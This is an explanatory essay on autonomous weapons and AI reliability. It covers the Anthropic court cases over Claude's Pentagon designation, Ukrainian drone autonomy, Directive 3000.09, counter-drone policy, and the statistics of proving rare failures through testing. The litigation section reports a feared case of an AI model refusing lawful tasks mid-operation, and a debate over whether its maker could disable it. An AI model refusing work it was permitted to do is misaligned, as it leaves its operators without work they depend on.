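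Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), former heads of the armed services, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. The court found no reasonable basis to believe Anthropic would do this, and the evidence showed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

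On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says this designation rests on a 2018 law whose broader definition covers risks from "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused a task during an operation, even if its maker meant no harm. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

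The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, but the California ruling blocked the wider measures.

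Neither ruling settled whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Both sides called the model unreliable, but Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse a lawful order. Reducing one of these risks can easily increase the other, because a model that holds back whenever it is uncertain will also hold back from some lawful attacks. A person who must approve each attack can guard against a wrong one, but can do nothing about a refusal without another way to fire.

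### People make mistakes too

One objection to this view is that people are dangerous decision-makers too. Soldiers kill civilians because they are frightened, tired or misinformed, and some do it deliberately. Scharre accepts this, but replies that identical machines all make the same mistake, which different people tend not to do.

For example, suppose 1,000 soldiers each decide on one attack a day, with a 1% chance of error. They will make about 10 wrong attacks a day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 identical weapons also make one attack each a day, and share a fault that has a 0.5% chance of being active each day. They average 5 wrong attacks a day, but these all come on about one day in 200, when all 1,000 weapons attack the wrong target. An army that looked only at the average would choose the weapons, and might not find out about the fault until it became active.

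Soldiers' mistakes are not completely independent either, since one false intelligence report can mislead a whole brigade. Operators of semi-autonomous weapons may also all see the same wrong label on their screens and approve the same wrong target. Having different people make the decisions therefore protects against mass error only if they have some information from outside the faulty software and enough time to use it.

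### If machines became better at telling soldiers from civilians

Even if machines one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, as Ronald Arkin hopes, that alone would not justify removing the person, because an army can use both. Defense One compares this to "centaur" chess, in which a team of a human and a computer is more likely to win than either alone. If a program wrongly marked 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles as targets, and a person checking its choices caught 80% of those errors, the rate of wrong attacks would fall from 2% to 0.4%. The person would also reject some real targets and take time over each decision.

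Waiting for human approval takes too long for most decisions a car makes. A robotaxi that needed permission to brake for a pedestrian would hit the person before permission arrived. Approval is more practical for many attacks, where a delay of a few minutes may only mean missing a target.

Human checking could also make the results worse, for instance if tired operators kept overruling a more accurate machine. Safety would then be a reason to let the machine decide, but the arguments from dignity and responsibility would not change. Anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to accept that some civilians might die who would have lived if the machine had decided. People sometimes accept such trade-offs. For example, many would want a human judge to pass a prison sentence even if a program made fewer mistakes.

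Armies could get much of the benefit of better machines by programming a weapon to block an attack when it detects civilians, while still requiring a person to approve every attack it allows. A fault in that program might block a lawful attack or fail to detect a civilian, but it could not start an attack by itself.

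## The view that war requires weapons that can work without supervision

A person can approve an attack only if they have a working link to the weapon and enough time to decide. Some military planners expect wars in which the link often fails and time runs out. They accept that weapons will contain faults, but they think an army that always waits for approval will lose more people and may lose the war.

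### Jamming, speed and numbers

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, the radio link is the critical weakness of today's drones. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then fall or drift off course. Drones also need a lot of people to operate them. A typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, 100 drones in the air at once would need 300 to 600 people.

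The argument from speed extends the one for ship-defence guns. Suppose 20 drones approach a base together at 50 metres a second, and its radar detects them 5 kilometres away. They will arrive in 100 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot has time to approve shots at only ten drones, and the other ten get through. A gun that picks its own targets and needs three seconds for each could fire at all 20 within a minute.

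The argument that war requires unsupervised weapons is most convincing for defence against incoming weapons. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, so a minute's delay matters less, although a target such as a mobile missile launcher may drive away in that time.

Planners also point to their opponents. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. But Russian planners can say the same about Ukraine and the United States. Each side then treats the other's progress as a reason to reduce supervision, whether or not anyone's weapons have become more reliable.

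### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target. They differ in how much they do after the last human command.

| Drone | Last human command | What the drone does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first-person-view drone | The pilot steers until impact | Nothing by design; if jamming cuts the link, it usually falls or drifts |
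| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot marks a target on the screen | Follows the target and steers into it, typically over the last few hundred metres |
| Basic Shahed-type long-range drone | The crew enters coordinates before launch | Flies there, often over hundreds of kilometres, and hits whatever is at that point |
| Russian V2U | The crew launches it towards an area | Searches for a target, chooses one and attacks it, according to Ukrainian military intelligence |

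Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile. These drones fly unsupervised for hours to strike places that a person has already chosen. A navigation fault can send one into a block of flats, but a drone without target recognition can't misidentify a target.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked bombers parked at Russian air bases with drones it had hidden in lorries nearby. Operators controlled the drones remotely through mobile-phone networks, with software as a back-up. The service said that when some drones lost their signal, the software took over, followed a planned route and set off the warhead at a target that planners had chosen beforehand. It is unclear how often this happened.

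The V2U is the closest of these to a fully autonomous weapon, but the evidence about it is thin. Ukrainian military intelligence described it in June 2025 after examining its components, which are better evidence of what a drone can do than of what it did in a particular attack. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, but it says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. CSIS describes the routine uses of AI in Ukraine in 2026 as narrower, mainly recognising targets and helping with navigation. Neither army publishes how often its software picks the wrong object.

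Jamming is a good reason to let a machine finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let it choose the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If its tracking software has a fault, it may switch from a tank to an ambulance, but only to an ambulance close to the tank. A drone that searches for its own targets can hit anything in its search area that resembles one. Both armies also avoid radio jamming by controlling some drones through a fibre-optic cable, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

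### Directive 3000.09 as an engineering rule

The US Department of Defense already has a rule for weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. Parts of it read like a safety standard, because it aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack.

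Under the directive, a weapon fails if it loses its intended function or can't perform as its designers intended. The listed causes include software coding errors, malfunctions, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. They also include cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain, jamming, decoys, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed even if its code has no errors.

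The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which does not require holding fire whenever there is a risk. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together. After the first round of operational testing, any further change must be checked to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. These checks should identify any new "operating state", such as a new search mode, and the Pentagon's testing director can order further tests of it. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states,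 such as from searching to attacking, the whole system may need testing again.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator. If the enemy has jammed its link to the operator, it can only end the engagement. Planners who want weapons to keep working under jamming must therefore set a long enough time and a large enough area before launch, which increases exposure to any fault.

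Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before a weapon enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures takes it outside the earlier approval.

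Several kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

These exemptions already address much of the argument from speed. A gun defending a base against 20 drones can fire without waiting for approval. Its makers can skip the senior review if an operator can step in, but they must still test the gun. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but that waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

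The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human input. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe American practice, but the text also permits weapons without a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

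It is also unclear how well developers follow the Pentagon's rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigated the Patriot failure under an earlier name, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six of the ten officials reported risks in using their projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects after deployment. The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI and included tools that are not weapons, so it doesn't prove a breach of Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring to detect when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests.

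### The order to update the directive

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not published a new version by late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report. None appears to have been published by early December either. Officials may have finished one internally, but the latest version outsiders could read was from 2023, so they could not tell whether the testing rules or exemptions had changed.

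The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". After the dispute with Anthropic, it also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects troops from a supplier who switches off a weapon during a battle, but it also prevents a company that discovers a dangerous bug from sending out a significant repair until officials agree.

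Outside experts want different things from the update. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. A fault in that software could misdirect a whole fleet even if every drone worked properly, so the proposal would apply the directive's tests where one bug could do the most harm. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to a complete overhaul.

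Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, but less reason to notice errors that hurt only civilians far from their own troops. Horowitz also thought it would be useful for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's draft defence bill would do some of this by writing parts of the directive's testing rules into law and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment" either.

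### The targeting doctrine and the new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not announce the change, and the only public edition dates from 2018. NDTV reports that in a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon says the speed of war and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

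That sentence describes a possibility and doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even so, the doctrine gives developers a reason to design weapons that need less supervision, and officials are rewriting the directive that contains the testing rules for such weapons.

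On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operation. The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

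CSIS says that the 2027 budget request includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body set up in late 2025 with $225 million. The Army has ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems so that units receive them by the 2028 financial year.

A single command could make weapons safer if it collected failure reports from every service and sent out fixes quickly. It could also put the same software into far more machines, so that one fault would affect all of them. The Senate's draft bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests. An organisation under pressure to field drones quickly would then also judge whether they were ready.

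### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon has moved fastest on weapons that stop drones because unauthorised drone flights have surged over American bases and other sensitive sites, some of them reportedly by coordinated swarms. "Small unmanned systems are the defining threat of our time," Hegseth wrote in a memo quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

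Hegseth signed the first version of the directive on 28 September 2026, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that this version told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The corrected copy of 5 November tells them to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The other corrections mainly concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

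ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memo's terms. Officials must use another service's earlier approvals and test results when they fit the case. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while others finish the paperwork. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and requests left unanswered for 30 days go to Hegseth's office.

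It is reasonable to count delay as a risk, because people can die while a working defence sits in a warehouse. Reusing a review also makes sense if nothing has changed, since a second team with the same checklist will probably find the same problems. But when several bases rely on one review, anything it misses is missed at all of them. Suppose a review has a 10% chance of missing a fault. If 20 bases each do an independent review, about two will miss the fault, and the other 18 can warn them. If all 20 rely on one review, there is a 10% chance that every base has the fault and nobody knows.

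The greater danger comes when something changes between one use and the next. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a change is material before the review that might reveal its effects. Directive 3000.09 is safer on this point for the weapons it covers, because it requires tests after a change to find out whether the change has created new behaviour.

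The Patriot battery at Dhahran shows how hard that judgment can be. It failed because it had been running for so long, but an official comparing it on paper with a working battery could have seen the same system, in the same configuration, used for the same purpose. Similarly, a counter-drone jammer that is harmless at a remote desert base may interfere with the radar, communications or satellite navigation of airliners at a base beside an airport.

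The memo leaves some safeguards in place, including the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons. Many of those weapons are not autonomous. In November, five departments signed an agreement under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, will assess systems proposed for use in the United States. The FAA can also restrict airspace if it finds a danger, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). The departments have not published the agreement. The FAA is better placed to catch interference with airliners than to find a fault that makes a gun mistake a bird for a drone.

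### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that want to remain free to use autonomous weapons often argue that these weapons need no new law. The United States has long held that the law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any other weapon. That law already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. On this view, a special rule would restrain the states that obey it but not opponents who ignore it.

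Türkiye put on record that the UN experts' report created no new obligations. It takes the word "must" in the text to mean only what each state's own treaties already require, according to a UN transcript. The delegate pointed out that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, and denied that accepting the text made its rules binding on everyone.

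The statement also supports the reply to this argument, because it shows that "existing law" differs from state to state. Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but neither the United States nor Türkiye is a member. The dispute over when an attack legally begins also affects how long a weapon may lawfully search, so two armies could use the same weapon in the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether they had obeyed the law.

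American policy is stricter than the position American diplomats took at the UN. Directive 3000.09 requires reliability tests, and legal reviews of new autonomous weapons and of changes to existing ones. The United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from the UN draft, including human review of targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. A government can consistently follow a rule at home and oppose it in a treaty, because it can waive or rewrite its own directive when a war goes badly. Supporters of a treaty want binding rules to prevent this, since an army under that pressure is the most likely to use a weapon before testing is finished.

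## Can testing show that dangerous bugs are rare enough?

All four views depend on how often a machine fails. Someone who judges robotaxis by their record needs a reliable estimate of their failure rate, and an army that wants a weapon to choose its own targets needs one before it uses the weapon in war. Testers can measure common failures quickly, but failures that kill people are rarer and take far more miles or hours to measure. The rarest may not appear before the machine enters service.

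### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a car drives *n* miles without a failure, and let *r* be its unknown chance of failing in any one mile. The chance of getting through all *n* miles is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the result, testers set this chance at 5%:

*e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n*

After *n* failure-free miles, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. For example, after 300 failure-free miles, we can be 95% confident that the car fails less than once per 100 miles on average. The same rule works for hours of flight or attacks by a weapon.

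Each failure during the test raises the limit, to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and about 6.3/*n* after two. The rule also assumes that the machine stays the same throughout and that the test resembles later use.

### How far present fleets have come

In the United States, 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. The US rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, the fleet would have to drive 294 million miles.

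In the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet must drive to answer harder questions, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The last column shows how long it would take at Waymo's current pace of about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, as reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

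| What the fleet must show about deaths | Miles needed | 100 cars | Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below the human one, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years | 55 years |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and at its pace then it would have reached about 360 million by early December. That is enough to pass the test in the top row only if nobody has died. Federal crash reports for the year to May 2026 include one death, the motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car. If that is the only death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Waymo would need about 431 million miles to bring the limit below 1.10, and would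 reach that total in spring 2027 if nobody else died.

The human figure includes every death regardless of fault, so it is fair to count a crash that the Waymo car did not cause. The comparison is still rough. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against the miles of both cars, while a fleet's rate counts it against the fleet's miles alone, which makes the fleet look worse. But the national rate also includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, which makes it easier for cars on city streets to beat.

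The 11 billion miles apply to a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers. A much safer fleet could prove its advantage in fewer miles. Driving 570 million miles with no more than two deaths would be enough to show that a fleet beat the 2025 human death rate, and a fleet with a rate 80% lower than that would have about an 87% chance of doing so. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027.

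Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, replied in an email to a list of safety engineers (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). He said that Kalra and Paddock were asking how a company could prove its cars safe before regulators allowed mass use, and Jones's 100,000 cars would already be in mass use. A large fleet can eventually show that regulators were right to allow it, but they have to decide without that evidence.

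Kalra and Paddock calculated that driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate below that of human drivers. A large fleet covers that distance in about a week, so Waymo's mileage is already strong evidence about ordinary crashes.

### When the required failure rate is far lower

Aircraft engineers set much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

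Road deaths are much easier to measure. At 25 miles an hour, human driving causes about one death every 3.6 million hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set the threshold for what they called ultrareliability at one failure in 10 million hours. By that standard, road deaths are just frequent enough to measure.

They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and predicting the next failure rate from the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target. But each successive bug shows up less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

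Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. This may be safer than using one version, but testers can't calculate the system's failure rate by multiplying the versions' rates, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version failed once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

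### How much earlier evidence helps

Before a car goes on the road, its engineers already know something about it, because they have reviewed the code, tested the parts and perhaps built similar cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to work out how much this knowledge should count. Bayesian statistics start with a degree of belief and adjust it as evidence arrives.

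For example, suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a car model has a serious fault. Cars with the fault would kill an average of five people per 100 million miles, and cars without it would kill 0.5. If a fleet of these cars drives 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 0.12%. If the engineers had started at 50%, it would fall to about 1.1%, which is still about nine times as high.

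Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft program fails once in a million hours instead of once in a billion. After 10,000 hours without a failure, that chance falls only to 9.9%, because even the worse program would almost certainly have passed. The test therefore gives engineers little more confidence than they had before it.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a product that had passed a long test and was made by a team with a good record. They concluded that the two kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In their view, even a company that achieved an extremely low failure rate could not know it had done so until the product had been in use for a very long time.

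Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini describe a standard for airliner software that set no numerical limit on software errors, because its writers did not trust any method of measuring them, and relied on good engineering practice and documentation instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials. Since a reactor needs better protection than that, designers must add separate safety mechanisms. A car company could similarly add an emergency brake with its own sensor, so that neither system would have to be nearly perfect.

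In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases, though probably not in all. He warns that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk.

### Updates, unfamiliar conditions and rare disasters

Kalra and Paddock's calculation applies to a car that doesn't change, but robotaxi companies keep revising their software. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives an update every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, testers who use only that version's miles can show only that its death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate.

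If an update leaves most of the program unchanged, the miles driven before it are still some evidence of safety. Suppose the old software killed 0.5 people per 100 million miles, and one update in 100 introduces a fault that kills someone every million miles. Such a fault would add 100 deaths per 100 million miles, so a 1% chance of it raises the expected rate just after an update from 0.5 to 1.5. After 3 million miles without a death, which a large fleet can drive in a week, the fault is very unlikely and the expected rate falls to about 0.55. But a subtler fault that killed someone every 50 million miles would take 150 million miles to rule out with the same confidence, or about nine months at Waymo's pace.

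Littlewood and Strigini mention evidence that some large programs eventually stop improving, because each repair is as likely to make them worse as better. They recommend keeping the parts of a system separate and their interactions simple, so that engineers can see what a change affects. This is difficult with a neural network, because retraining it on pictures of snow can change how it processes pictures of rain.

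Tests can also mislead when the machine later works somewhere different. If a fleet drives 10 million miles without an injury, the upper limit on its injury rate is 0.3 per million miles. But if only 100,000 of those miles were in snow, the upper limit for snow is 30 per million. In a new city where a fifth of driving is in snow, the fleet could therefore cause about six injuries per million miles without contradicting the test.

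Waymo says its safety record held up as its operating environment changed substantially, and gives Atlanta as an example. Over 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark. That is good evidence that the software can handle a new city, but the distance is too short to judge the worst crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the same miles, which means they would have had about a 30% chance of having none.

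Companies sometimes find a problem before it appears in crash counts. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, according to *Data*. Federal records contained no crash of that kind in Phoenix.

Testing can also miss rare bugs that do most of the harm. Suppose one bug injures one person every million miles on average, while another strikes only once every billion miles but disables the brakes of a whole fleet and injures 2,000 people. Together they injure an average of three people per million miles, and the rare bug accounts for two of the three. A test of 300 million miles has a 74% chance of missing the rare bug, and testers would then report about one injury per million miles.

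### Simulation and deliberately hard tests

A company can simulate a billion miles in far less time than its cars would need to drive them. However, the 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If nobody has programmed a bus with a pivot in the middle, the simulation won't reveal that a car can't track one, and simulators also have their own bugs.

Simulation saves the most time for software that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would still need over a million years of testing to meet their strict target. A program that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years, and one used monthly would need 16 days. Software for a weapon that rarely fires may not get this saving, because it would have to process sensor data continuously to know when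 to fire. Someone would also have to establish the right answer for every test.

Testers can also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary driving. Suppose a car meets a child running out from behind a parked vehicle once every million miles. If it avoids a dummy in all 300 trials on a test track, its chance of hitting the child is below 1% per encounter. That means less than one collision per 100 million miles, which would take 300 million miles of ordinary driving to establish. The calculation depends on the estimate of how often such encounters happen and on how closely the dummy resembles a real child. It also covers only the situations that testers thought to include.

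Automated tools can look for situations that people have not thought of, as *Mission (Im)Possible* did for drone autopilots. AI systems now also find flaws by reading code. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a contest for such systems. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted (86%), as well as 18 real ones.

Planting flaws in software lets organisers measure how many a search misses. If a tool finds 86% of planted flaws and real flaws are equally easy to find, it misses about 14 of every 100 real flaws. But organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about. The contest also concerned security flaws in ordinary software, so its results are weak evidence about errors such as a car mistaking a child for a shadow. Repairing many bugs doesn't prove that few remain either, because a program in which 100 bugs were found may well have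 more.

### What a mathematical proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must do, and a checking program confirms a proof that the code does it for every permitted input. Such a proof can rule out a bug that would appear once in a trillion miles. No amount of driving could do this, because driving tests only a sample of the possible inputs.

Such proofs used to take specialists years, but AI is making them much easier to produce. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this work, and 27% of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. By late 2026, newer models could write much longer proofs. An AI's mistakes matter less here than in ordinary programming because the checker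 rejects faulty proofs.

The checker can't determine whether the specification is right. Littlewood and Strigini list the correctness of the specification among the assumptions that can fail in practice. Engineers could have proved that the Patriot's range gate stayed accurate for 14 hours, and the proof would have been correct but useless to a crew that ran the system for 100 hours. If an AI writes both the program and the specification, someone still has to read the specification very carefully.

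Perception is the hardest part of the software to specify. Engineers can prove that a car with certain brakes on a certain road surface will stop before any obstacle its software detects, but not that the software will detect every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of how pedestrians look to a camera. Proof is therefore most useful for planning software, stop commands and limits on speed or location, and road tests are needed for the rest.

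### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as "the car detects cyclists at night", and gives evidence for each. Waymo uses one to judge whether its software is ready for the road. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, kvynlim's guide to the company's publications, dates this approach to a 2023 white paper and says it replaced reports that mainly described Waymo's work.

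A safety case can combine every kind of evidence, and reviewers can see which claims have little support. But a long document full of test results may rest on one wrong assumption. Suppose the death rate is one per billion miles if a case's assumptions are right, but there is a 5% chance that a crucial one is wrong and the rate is 100 per billion. The expected rate is then about six per billion. That is still below the human rate of 11, but about five of those six deaths come from the 5% chance that the assumption is wrong. Reviewers would do more good by checking that assumption than by asking for more tests of everything else.

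Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods companies used. They recommended pilot projects, and regulations that change on a planned schedule as evidence comes in. The gradual expansion of robotaxi services roughly follows this pattern. It is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, although the first passengers and pedestrians take more risk than later ones.

### Why weapons are harder to test

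Every robotaxi trip adds evidence about how often the software fails. Armies test weapons in small numbers, because missiles are expensive and nobody can stage a realistic battle among real civilians. If a weapon attacks the right target in all of 30 trials, its error rate could still be 10%, or 100 wrong attacks in 1,000 launches. An army would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and many more to show this separately for fog, forests and towns.

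Battlefields also differ from test ranges in ways that designers don't foresee. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article on a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an October 2020 video in which a sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if they know about it, but if it never appeared in testing, they have no reason to doubt the machine until after it has fired.

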